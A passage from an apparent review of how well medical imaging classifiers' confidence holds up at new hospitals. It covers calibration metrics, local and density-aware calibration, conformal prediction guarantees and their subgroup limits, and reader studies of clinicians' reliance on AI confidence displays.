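The ECE hardly moved, but confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four rows. A temperature below 1 always raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, unless it is exactly 50%. The four rises therefore reflect one finding, that the models were underconfident on the Stanford cases. The Brier score is a better measure of whether the added confidence did harm in Boston, because it penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration. For effusion it rose from 0.182 to 0.187 with ResNet and from 0.159 to 0.162 with DenseNet. The ranking was unchanged, so the probabilities had become slightly worse.

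ECE can mislead when a disease is rare. ResNet's ECE for pneumothorax was 8.0 points at Stanford and only 2.2 in Boston, although it ranked patients less accurately in Boston. A model could get an ECE near zero there just by giving every patient a 5.9% risk, the share of Boston X-rays that showed a pneumothorax. Small samples also inflate ECE. If 202 images were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold about 13. In a bin that size with a true accuracy of 90%, the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by about seven points on average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the ordinary ECE estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

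In most comparisons, ECE was worse on the Boston X-rays with no other abnormality. Zhang and colleagues point out that most positive X-rays in CheXpert show several conditions, so patients with only one are further from the training data. That would fit the idea that confidence is less reliable where data are sparse, but they did not measure density. Pneumothorax was also more than twice as common in this group, which could have raised the ECE by itself.

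### Larger studies of calibration after a move

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Four of the tasks used medical images, namely chest X-rays (again from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The team compared ten ways of adjusting confidence after training and found that better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on the source data. This trade-off appeared on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides.

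For single networks, the most reliable remedy was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, when fitting the temperature. The number of photographs was about a tenth of the size of the calibration set. This probably helps because no confident answer is right for a picture of a texture, so the fitted temperature rises and the network's predictions become less confident everywhere, including at the original hospital, where this may not be needed. With ensembles of three networks, adding textures often made calibration worse, and it was better to calibrate each network in the ordinary way before averaging.

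Roschewitz and colleagues measured ECE and Brier scores but not confidence on wrong predictions, so their findings don't test that part of the Boston result. They do support the more general conclusion that good calibration at the source is a poor predictor of calibration elsewhere.

The gap can be far larger than it was for chest X-rays. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers of white blood cells on the features of 15 pretrained networks. The average ECE was 0.4 points on the source collection and 35 points on three others, which came from different microscopes and laboratories. A temperature fitted on the source collection reduced the error on those three only to 32 points, because the classifiers were already calibrated on the source and the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting the temperature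 with labels from the new collections reduced the error to 7 points.

Decision thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues tuned a threshold for each finding at the training hospital, then used it on X-rays from Stanford. DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of 121 X-rays with oedema, although its AUROC for oedema was still above 82%. Patients with oedema mostly scored higher than other patients, but nearly all of their scores were below the old threshold. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so the hospital could not have corrected the problem by assuming that the network misses more cases of every finding.

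A change in how common the disease is can produce such a shift by itself. Suppose a calibrated network gives a patient a 20% risk at a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease. At a hospital where 10% have it, and where sick and healthy patients look the same as before, the odds of disease are

new odds = old odds × (0.10/0.90) / (0.05/0.95),

or about 2.1 times as high. The patient's risk is really 35%, and a patient to whom the network gives 50% has a risk of 68%. No temperature can make this correction, because temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%. The hospital has to add a constant to the network's output z as well as rescaling it, and it needs local cases to estimate both.

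### Errors that cancel

Even a local check can be too coarse. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two regions of feature space, each containing half of the patients. The network is right 90% of the time in the dense region and 50% of the time in the sparse one, and its confidence is 70% in both. Overall accuracy is also 70%, so the ECE is zero, even though the network is underconfident by 20 points in the dense region and overconfident by 20 points in the sparse one. Temperature scaling would not help, because a single temperature shifts confidence in the same direction in both regions.

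The two regions could equally be hidden subgroups, such as pneumothorax patients with and without a drain. To find such errors without knowing the groups in advance, Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, proposed the local calibration error (LCE). In the notation of the earlier kernel estimate, it is

LCE(z) = |Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h) (p̂ᵢ − rᵢ)| / Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h),

where p̂ᵢ is the network's confidence for held-out case i, rᵢ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the sums include only cases in the same confidence bin as the new image. The three cases in the kernel example had weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and a weighted accuracy of 89%. If the network's confidence was 95% for all three, the local error is six points.

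Luo and colleagues used t-SNE to reduce the feature space to two dimensions and mapped this error for a network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. In the confidence bin with the best average calibration, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.61 points, but the average LCE was 4.11. They conclude that overconfident and underconfident predictions are in separate areas of the map. Some of the difference must be chance, since the LCE is an absolute value and is above zero in any small neighbourhood, even with a perfectly calibrated network.

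The width h again determines what the measure means. With a very wide neighbourhood, the largest LCE becomes the largest error of any confidence bin. With a very narrow one, each neighbourhood contains a single case and the largest LCE approaches 100 points. Luo and colleagues prove that the estimates are accurate everywhere given enough cases, but the number of cases their guarantee requires grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the smallest average weight of the cases around any location. If coverage of the sparsest region halves, the guarantee requires roughly 16 times as many cases.

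The proposed remedy, LoRe, replaces the network's confidence with the weighted accuracy of nearby held-out cases in the same confidence bin. These local accuracies in effect form a reliability map. On face photographs and two tabular social datasets, LoRe halved the worst group's calibration error on average, without being given the groups. The tests included no medical images.

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, tested local calibration on a medical dataset of microscope images of tissue cells. Their method learns new features so that an image's neighbours have similar diagnoses, and trains the network's probabilities to match the frequencies of diagnoses among those neighbours. It had the lowest average local error of the methods compared, at 1.4 points, and raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.0%. But its largest local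 error was 73 points, compared with 69 for the best method on that measure.

Those extremes may come from neighbourhoods with hardly any cases. Barbera and colleagues count the cases in a neighbourhood as 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ are scaled to add up to 1. Weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 before scaling give 2.3 cases, and the uncertainty in their error bound shrinks only with the square root of that number. They had about 40,000 images for calibration, and few hospitals could label that many.

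### Adjusting confidence for density

A developer with fewer cases can ask a simpler question than where an image lies, namely how isolated it is. Xiong and colleagues define an image's proximity as

D = exp(−average distance to its ten nearest neighbours),

so that D is close to 1 in a dense region and close to 0 in a sparse one. They take the neighbours from the held-out images, though a region that is sparse in these will usually be sparse in training images too. They then examined 504 public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and compared predictions from the densest and sparsest fifths that had the same average confidence.

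If a given level of confidence implied the same accuracy everywhere, the networks would be equally accurate in the two groups. Accuracy differed significantly for more than 80% of the networks, and most were less accurate, and therefore more overconfident, in the sparse group. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the difference. Xiong and colleagues also report that accuracy was 32 points higher on training images than on new ones in sparse regions, but only 0.6 points higher in dense regions. This suggests that networks memorise isolated images instead of learning from them, which may explain the difference between the groups.

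This is the best evidence so far that density contains information about accuracy beyond the network's own confidence, but it comes from everyday photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) examined four biomedical collections and found that lessons about calibration from ImageNet and similar collections carried over to them only to a limited extent. The effect also varies in size. On photographs of plants and animals, the ECE was 4.91 points with separate bins for proximity and 4.85 without them, so very little miscalibration had cancelled out in the ordinary ECE.

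Proximity-informed calibration corrects the confidence with Bayes' rule:

P(correct | p̂, D) = f₁ / (f₁ + f₀ · w/c),

where f₁ and f₀ measure how common this combination of confidence and proximity is among correct and wrong predictions, and w/c is the ratio of wrong to correct predictions overall. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time. If a combination is three times as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones, the corrected confidence is 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1/0.9) = 75%. A second version sorts the held-out cases into bins by both confidence and proximity and moves each confidence part of the way towards the accuracy in its bin, halfway by default. In the example of two regions, it would change 70% to 80% in the dense region and to 60% in the sparse one, leaving errors of ten points.

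The method uses two numbers per image instead of hundreds, so it needs far fewer cases than a map, but still more than Zhang and colleagues had. The standard proximity-informed ECE has 15 bins for confidence and ten for proximity, and 202 images would average fewer than two for each of the 150 combinations. The method also treats isolated images alike if the network is equally confident about them. The oddly exposed X-ray of an obvious lung collapse and an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease could get the same correction, even if the network is nearly always right about images like the first.

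*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) objects that making confidence independent of proximity is not guaranteed to improve calibration. Xiong and colleagues, however, prove that their second version cannot worsen the Brier score for two classes, given enough data. The proof assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the held-out cases, which is not true at a new hospital.

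Density-aware calibration is meant for that situation. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each image its own temperature,

T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L,

where s_l is the distance from the image to its k-th nearest training image in layer l of the network. They fit the weights on labelled held-out cases from the source. Suppose one layer counts, with w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 0.5. An image at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of 1.0, and one at distance 1.4 gets 1.5, which lowers a confidence of 80% to 72%. The distance weights cannot be negative, so the method assumes that isolation never justifies more confidence.

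Tomani and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other corruption. For one ImageNet network, the average ECE was 10.5 points without calibration, 4.5 with temperature scaling and 3.5 with density added. For one network on a smaller collection, adding density lowered the average ECE only from 8.80 to 8.77. These results are indirect evidence about sparse regions, because they show that distance helps to set the temperature, but Tomani and colleagues did not report how overconfident the networks were at each distance.

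Roschewitz and colleagues later tried the method on medical images. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from a different scanner, had little effect on chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with some other methods. A hospital could not have predicted its outcome from the results on photographs.

### Checking a map with local cases

The accuracy figures on a map from another hospital are hypotheses until someone checks them on local labelled cases. Conformal guarantees do not remove the need for this check, because they also assume that new patients resemble the labelled ones.

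A small number of cases can refute a figure, but confirming one is harder. If the map shows 90% for a region and the network is right about only 38 of 50 local patients there, the figure is almost certainly too high, since a result that bad would occur about 0.3% of the time if the true accuracy were 90%. If the network is instead right about 44 of the 50, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 94%, which includes 90% but also accuracies that a doctor might find unacceptable.

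A hospital that cannot afford to check every region could adjust the whole map at once:

logit(a_new) = α + β · logit(a_old),

where logit(a) is the logarithm of a/(1 − a), a_old is the accuracy on the old map, and the hospital estimates α and β from all its local cases together. If β is 1 and the odds of a correct prediction have halved, a region at 95% drops to about 90% and one at 80% drops to 67%. Two numbers take far fewer cases to estimate than a separate accuracy for each region.

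However, this adjustment assumes that the regions keep the same order of accuracy, and the relation between a score and accuracy can reverse. Chapagai and colleagues trained an error detector at one hospital, partly on how strongly a heatmap concentrated on the chest. At that hospital, after allowing for the network's confidence, DenseNet's positive findings were slightly more likely to be wrong when the heatmap was more concentrated. In Vietnam they were less likely to be wrong, and including heatmap concentration lowered the detector's AUROC by 2.3 points. If the order of two regions on a map reversed in the same way, adjusting all the figures together could make the figures for both regions worse, and the hospital would need labelled cases from each region to notice.

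## Conformal prediction: what can be promised for a group of patients

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true one. A hospital can get this guarantee with a few hundred labelled cases, without assuming anything about how accuracy varies across the feature space. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested the method on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). Their AI system misdiagnosed 14 of 794 biopsies when it had to choose between "benign" and "cancer" every time. With conformal prediction it made one error, but it left 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist to decide.

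### From held-out cases to a set of diagnoses

Conformal prediction needs a trained network and some labelled cases held out for calibration. For each of these cases, it computes a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the network's output, usually 1 minus the probability the network gave that diagnosis. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the tolerated error rate. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis the same way and returns all those at or below the threshold.

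Suppose a network chooses between mole, melanoma and keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). A hospital has 19 labelled photographs and tolerates an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 18th-lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.45, 0.62 and 0.88, the threshold is 0.62, and the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, or 38%.

| Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Set |
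|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 3% | mole |
| 50% | 42% | 8% | mole, melanoma |
| 36% | 34% | 30% | empty |

The second patient needs a doctor's decision. So does the third, for whom no diagnosis fits as well as true diagnoses usually do.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even for a useless network, which would just produce large sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the general statement, which is

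P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new patient's image, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the set. The calibration cases and the new patient must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

The coverage probability is an average over new patients and calibration samples, so it is not the probability that the prediction set contains the true label for a particular patient.

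### One error in 794 biopsies

Olsson and colleagues trained their system on 6,951 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial, calibrated it on 837 from other men and tested it on 794 from a third group. They calibrated the two diagnoses separately, comparing "cancer" only with the 366 calibration biopsies that contained cancer and "benign" only with the 471 that did not. This gives a separate guarantee for patients with cancer, which is the conformal counterpart of sensitivity. The method works for new patients, whose diagnosis is unknown, because it tests each possible diagnosis against its own class.

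Olsson and colleagues set the tolerated error rate, α, at 0.1%, which was too strict for the size of their calibration sets. With n calibration cases of a class, the standard formula can exclude that diagnosis only if 1/(n + 1) is at most α, which requires nine cases at a 10% error rate and 999 at 0.1%. They had 471 benign cases and 366 cancers, so the formula would have returned both diagnoses for every biopsy. Olsson and colleagues instead describe using the proportion of calibration cases with more extreme scores, which can be zero. They therefore presumably excluded a diagnosis whenever it fitted worse than in every calibration case of its class. By the ranking argument, the error rate of this rule is at most 1/472, or 0.21%, for benign biopsies and 1/367, or 0.27%, for cancers. The test results are consistent with these limits, with no errors among 440 benign biopsies and one among 354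 cancers. However, the limits assume that the biopsies are independent, and each man contributed about seven.

The system gave a single diagnosis for 619 biopsies, and 618 of those diagnoses were correct. Without flagging, it would probably have misdiagnosed about 13 of the 175 biopsies it flagged, so most of the flagged predictions were correct. Olsson and colleagues compare their 0.1% error rate with a reported 2% for pathologists, but the pathologists' rate presumably includes the difficult biopsies that the system did not have to diagnose.

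Grading the cancers from 1 to 5 was harder, and the system alone gave 33% of them the wrong grade. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, conformal prediction gave 132 cancers the correct single grade and 153 a set of several grades that included the correct one. Another 62 sets were wrong and seven were empty, so the failure rate was 19.5%, just within the limit. But if all 62 wrong sets contained a single grade, only 68% of the single grades were right, hardly more than the 67% without conformal prediction. Large sets are more likely to contain the true grade, so the failures can concentrate among the small ones. A map that showed "80%" for these patients would overstate how far a doctor can trust a single grade.

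The prediction sets reflected how much experts disagree. On 87 biopsies that 23 pathologists graded independently, sets with a tolerated error rate of 20% contained 83% of the pathologists' individual grades.

These error rates are from a 2022 system. Newer pathology models may have lower error rates, but the mathematical limits of the guarantee are the same for any network.

### Another scanner and unusual tissue

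Olsson and colleagues trained the system on images from one brand of scanner, then tested it on 449 slides scanned with both that brand and another. The error rates stayed within the tolerated limits on images from the familiar scanner but exceeded them at every setting on images from the other, even though the tissue was identical. The change of scanner had broken exchangeability, much as a change of hospital breaks calibration.

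A hospital can at least detect such a failure quickly. Olsson and colleagues compared the distribution of the predictions with that of the calibration set, and estimated that 49 biopsies were enough to detect the new scanner. For two sets of biopsies from another laboratory as well as another scanner, they needed 10 and 12. A significant difference shows that something has changed, but measuring the new error rate takes more cases.

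They also collected 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including rare cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer. The system alone got 44 of them wrong (25%). Conformal prediction reduced the errors to three but flagged 143 biopsies (80%). It cleared none of the 108 benign lookalikes, returning both diagnoses for 106 and "cancer" for the other two.

Those two were among six biopsies of Cowper's glands, small glands near the prostate. The sets contained the true diagnosis for four of the six, at a nominal confidence of 99.9%. Six cases are too few to estimate that rate, and the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 90%. But if the true error rate were 0.21%, the chance of two or more errors in six would be less than one in 10,000. The guarantee for benign biopsies as a whole did not hold for this type.

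### How 90% overall can hide 60% in a rare group

Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to a rare group.

| Patients | Number | Set contains the diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 870 | 91.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall coverage exactly meets the hospital's 90% target, and coverage for patients outside the rare group is slightly higher. If the rare group made up only 1% of patients, its coverage could be zero and overall coverage could still reach 90%.

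Calibrating each diagnosis separately doesn't remove the problem, because a diagnosis can contain hidden groups. A 90% coverage guarantee for patients with pneumothorax could hold even if coverage is high for those with a chest drain and low for those without one.

### Why no useful method covers every location

Building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every location in feature space for every possible distribution of patients.

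Suppose a method had this guarantee, and every lesion at some location is a mole. Consider a second population that is identical except in a tiny area around that location, where every lesion is a melanoma. If the area is small enough, the calibration sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the data will look the same in both populations. The method must include "melanoma" at that location at least 90% of the time in the second population. It must therefore do the same in the first, where melanoma never occurs at that location.

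The argument works for every diagnosis, so each one must appear in the set at least 90% of the time. With five cancer grades, the average set would contain at least 4.5 of them. The only exceptions are locations that recur exactly, which practically never happens with images. Narrow intervals for local accuracy are impossible for a similar reason. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still lists the result among the field's fundamental limits.

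A hospital might settle for less and ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients, however the group is defined. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that a simple but wasteful way to achieve this is to use a method that misses only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in one group with 10% of the patients, that group's error rate is 5%. The paper also proves that, for numerical outcomes such as a fall in blood pressure, no method can do much better, so protecting every possible group of that size requires intervals about as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage across all patients.

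### Groups fixed beforehand

A guarantee for each group is possible if the hospital names a limited number of groups before it looks at the calibration results. It then calculates a separate threshold from each group's cases, and the ranking argument applies within each group. Vovk proves the guarantee for any such division, including divisions by diagnosis.

Each group needs its own calibration cases, and the formal minimum of nine is misleadingly low. The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, but a hospital has only one, which may be unrepresentative. Vovk's result for a single sample gives the following figures for a tolerated error rate of 10%.

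| Calibration cases in the group | Average error rate | Error rate exceeded by one sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 28% |
| 19 | 10% | 23% |
| 99 | 10% | 15% |
| 999 | 10% | 12% |

Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give each patient the loosest threshold of any sufficiently large group the patient belongs to. A group could even be everyone within some distance of a point in feature space, which comes close to a guarantee for similar patients.

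The number of cases needed depends on how flexible the family of balls is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the balls can separate in every possible way, and it is one more than the number of features. Barber and colleagues show that the method is efficient if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n), where δ is the smallest group's share of patients and n is the number of calibration cases. Ignoring an unspecified constant, this condition requires well over 950,000 cases for groups of at least 10% with 500 features, but only well over 1,700 on a flat map. However, groups on a flat map again mix patients who may have been far apart in the original space.

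Localised methods replace the groups with weighted neighbourhoods, which give more weight to calibration cases closer to the new patient. In the simplest version, the new patient has a weight of 1, and the method can exclude a diagnosis at a 10% error rate only if the neighbours' weights add up to at least 9. An isolated patient whose neighbours have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, a total of 1.8, therefore gets a set containing every diagnosis. This reflects the lack of nearby data but doesn't narrow the diagnosis. RLCP, a method by Hore and Barber, randomises the neighbourhood to keep the overall guarantee valid. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that the same patient may then get different sets on different runs.

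In a recent study of lesion outlining, separate thresholds for two groups of pixels helped catch errors that a single threshold missed. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, trained a network to predict which pixels of an outline were wrong and highlighted the riskiest ones for a reviewer. They used conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction, to choose how many pixels to highlight so that the expected share of missed errors stayed below a target. A single threshold for the whole image met the target overall but missed 32% of the errors away from the outline's edge on skin photographs and 36% on breast ultrasound. These errors include missed parts of a lesion, which a reviewer who only follows the edge won't find. Separate thresholds for the edge and the rest of the image reduced the figures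 to 19% and 21%, while the highlighted area grew by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points of the image. On skin photographs from another collection, the share of missed errors exceeded both targets under the old thresholds. Recalibrating with 100 local images brought the average back below them.

### Sharing information between sparse groups

Zhong and colleagues try to help groups that are too small for thresholds of their own. Their method, stochastic grouping conformal prediction (SGCP), learns a few typical patterns of scores and describes each patient as a mixture of them:

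F(s | x) = w₁(x)F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)F_K(s),

where F_k(s) is the percentile of score s in pattern k and the weights w_k(x) add up to 1. Suppose a score of 0.6 is at the 99th percentile for easy images and at the 75th for hard ones. For a patient who is 70% easy and 30% hard, it is at 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 75, or about the 92nd percentile. For a patient who is 20% easy, it is at about the 80th. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, SGCP would exclude the diagnosis for the first patient and keep it for the second. Patients from different groups contribute to the same patterns, so a small group can borrow evidence from larger ones.

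Zhong and colleagues tested SGCP on hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records without images. The main figures appear to be for a three-class prediction of how soon a patient would enter intensive care. The gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between a group's coverage and the 90% target. The groups are based on race, sex and type of insurance.

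| Method | Answers per set, 2,000 admissions | Gap, 2,000 admissions | Answers per set, all admissions | Gap, all admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.07 | 34.4 | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Separate threshold for every combination of groups | 3.00 | 10.0 | 2.80 | 19.7 |
| RLCP | 1.65 | 4.2 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| FaReG (finds groups with low coverage) | 1.60 | 4.1 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| SGCP | 1.06 | 3.3 | 1.11 | 0.8 |

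With 2,000 admissions, separate thresholds for every combination returned all three answers every time, so coverage was 100%, which counts as a gap of ten points. SGCP had the smallest gap and the smallest sets. With all the data, FaReG had a slightly smaller gap than SGCP.

The first row is hard to believe. Even if one of two groups had 100% coverage, an average gap of 27 points would mean about 46% coverage in the other. Overall coverage was 90.8%, so the second group could contain only about 17% of patients, which is implausible for men or women. Coverage also varied by more than ten points between runs, a spread one would expect with about six calibration cases. The comparison with RLCP and FaReG is therefore more informative than the apparent improvement over ordinary conformal prediction.

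The gains on images were smaller. On photographs of skin lesions, the gap was 6.0 points for SGCP and 7.3 for ordinary conformal prediction, and on chest X-rays it was about 1.2 for both. The groups in these tests came from recorded patient information, so the results don't show whether SGCP would protect a hidden group, such as patients without a chest drain.

When Zhong and colleagues grouped patients by their position in feature space instead of by their scores, the gap rose from 0.8 to 4.1 points on MIMIC-IV. On 400 microscope images of breast tissue, where the groups were the four diagnoses, it rose from 6.2 to 12.4 points. Patients with similar features did not necessarily have similar errors, which is directly relevant to reliability maps.

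SGCP still guarantees coverage only on average across patients. For a particular group, Zhong and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ measures how far the group's adjusted scores differ from everyone else's. Borrowing evidence from other groups can improve a small group's prediction sets, but a hospital needs labelled cases from the small group to estimate Δ and check the result. With 100 such cases, the paper's bound includes a margin of about 15 percentage points due to the group's sample size alone.

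### A few broad regions in place of a smooth surface

A map could show a few broad regions, each with its own count and success rate, instead of a separate number for every location. The following invented example uses a hospital with 1,000 labelled held-out chest X-rays.

| Region | Labelled cases | Correct | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front view, fixed machine | 600 | 564 | 94% (92% to 96%) |
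| Front view, portable machine | 300 | 258 | 86% (82% to 89%) |
| Side view | 94 | 75 | 80% (71% to 87%) |
| New scanner | 6 | 5 | too few cases |

All patients in a region would see the same figure, labelled as the region's average. If the network outputs conformal sets, the map could also show how often the sets contained the true diagnosis, how often they contained only one diagnosis, and how often that single diagnosis was correct. It would also need separate counts for patients with the disease to show sensitivity.

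As with map cells, the hospital has to fix the regions before it counts the errors. It can define them using recorded facts or a separate set of images, but it has to be able to place a new patient in a region without knowing the diagnosis. A region can therefore be based on the type of machine but not on "Cowper's glands", since someone has to recognise the tissue first. If doctors know of a dangerous group they can recognise, such as patients without a chest drain, the hospital can make that group a separate region and collect cases for it.

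The new scanner's row should stay blank until it has more cases. Merging its six X-rays into the first region would fill the row and lower that region's accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.9%, but patients from the new scanner would then see a figure based almost entirely on images from another machine.

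## What clinicians do when shown a model's confidence

A map of accuracy helps patients only if the clinicians who read it make better decisions. Clinicians can accept a wrong prediction (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance). A good confidence display would reduce both errors by making clinicians more sceptical of wrong predictions than of right ones. Researchers test this in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose images with different kinds of help.

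### Right advice and wrong advice

A model's advice usually corrects some mistakes and causes others. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced doctors looked for broken bones in children, first alone and then with a model's output. The output led them to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to change another 1.5% from right to wrong. An ideal confidence display would prevent these new mistakes without losing the corrections.

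If a is the share of the model's predictions that are right, a doctor's accuracy with the model is

A = a · R + (1 − a) · W,

where R is the doctor's accuracy when the prediction is right and W is the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong. Underreliance lowers R and overreliance lowers W. A study that reports only A cannot tell them apart.

In a 2022 American experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI assistant. The researchers had made six of the suggestions right and two wrong. The physicians' final diagnoses were right 89% of the time when the suggestion was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% if they had copied every suggestion. All the physicians saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have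 made alone.

Each suggestion came with a confidence between 65% and 94%, which the researchers chose at random. The percentages therefore contained no information about which suggestions were wrong, and no one could have improved W by using them. They had no significant effect on how sure the physicians were of their own diagnoses, but they did interact with the boxes drawn around suspicious areas. When the suggestion was right, non-radiologists benefited from the boxes only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists benefited only if it was low.

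### Percentages and uncertainty scores

The newest of these studies, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), showed real uncertainty scores to only five medical experts. Like RelAI's density check, the score is based on how badly a network reconstructs its input, but it gives more weight to the features that influenced the prediction. The experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with a prediction and its score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty.

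The experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. That is plausible, but nobody read the images without the scores, and the experts might have agreed with even more of the wrong predictions that way. Half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so their scores were misleading.

The experts then saw which features had contributed to the uncertainty. When the uncertainty score had been appropriate, this mostly moved their confidence in the right direction. The effect was mixed for the wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four of 15 responses the experts became more confident in the wrong prediction. They explained that the display matched their own reasons for doubt.

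Explanations can also help a doctor decide what information to collect. In another example, a model of lung cancer risk wrongly predicted cancer, and the largest part of its uncertainty came from a yes-or-no entry for smoking. An oncologist responded that one would have to know how much the patient smoked, a question that a single uncertainty score would not have suggested.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested how 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, responded to a model's confidence shown as ordinary percentages. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then with a network's predictions, and then with a probability for each diagnosis. Two later stages added the suspected location of the tumour. The network, trained on a public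 collection of 780 images, was right 81% of the time. UTMap's developers apparently used the same collection.

Showing a confidence below 90% lowered clinicians' trust in a prediction and their agreement with it by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing no percentage. Clinicians also took longer over these predictions. Both effects are roughly what a designer would want, provided the network is wrong more often at low confidence. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but in the results the increase was 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

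Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence lowered accuracy, which they attribute to overreliance, but the size of the drop is unclear. The published effects are 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). For both to be correct, the first estimate's standard error would have to be about 30 times smaller than the second's, although both come from the same experiment of about 1,100 readings. If someone accidentally swapped the two effects, the standard errors would be 3.7 and 3.6 points, which is normal for a sample of this size, and high confidence would have lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

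Even that would not establish overreliance. The images with high confidence differed from the others, so their difficulty could have contributed. So could tiredness, since every clinician saw the percentages after the plain predictions. To show overreliance, the study would have had to report the clinicians' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong predictions.

### Confidence, training and trust

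A display can also change how sure doctors are without changing their diagnoses. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reconsidered them with a model's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. The study had no group that reread the mammograms without the model's output, so the second look may explain part of the increase. A resident who becomes more certain of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to ask a colleague, and a study that counts only diagnoses would not detect the added certainty.

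Experience gives some protection against wrong estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents evaluated breast images with risk estimates, some of them wrong. Advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of following a wrong estimate that early-stage residents had. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would have followed about 8%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.03 to 0.30, so the difference is large but its exact size is uncertain. A display that is safe for specialists could still mislead less experienced doctors, who would probably rely on it most.

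Many studies measure trust, which is easier to collect than accuracy. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* cites a survey in which pathologists saw the image areas that raised or lowered the confidence of a prediction. About 70% agreed that this increased their trust. More trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable. In the formula above, trusting every prediction more raises R and lowers W.

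### Three categories for brain scans

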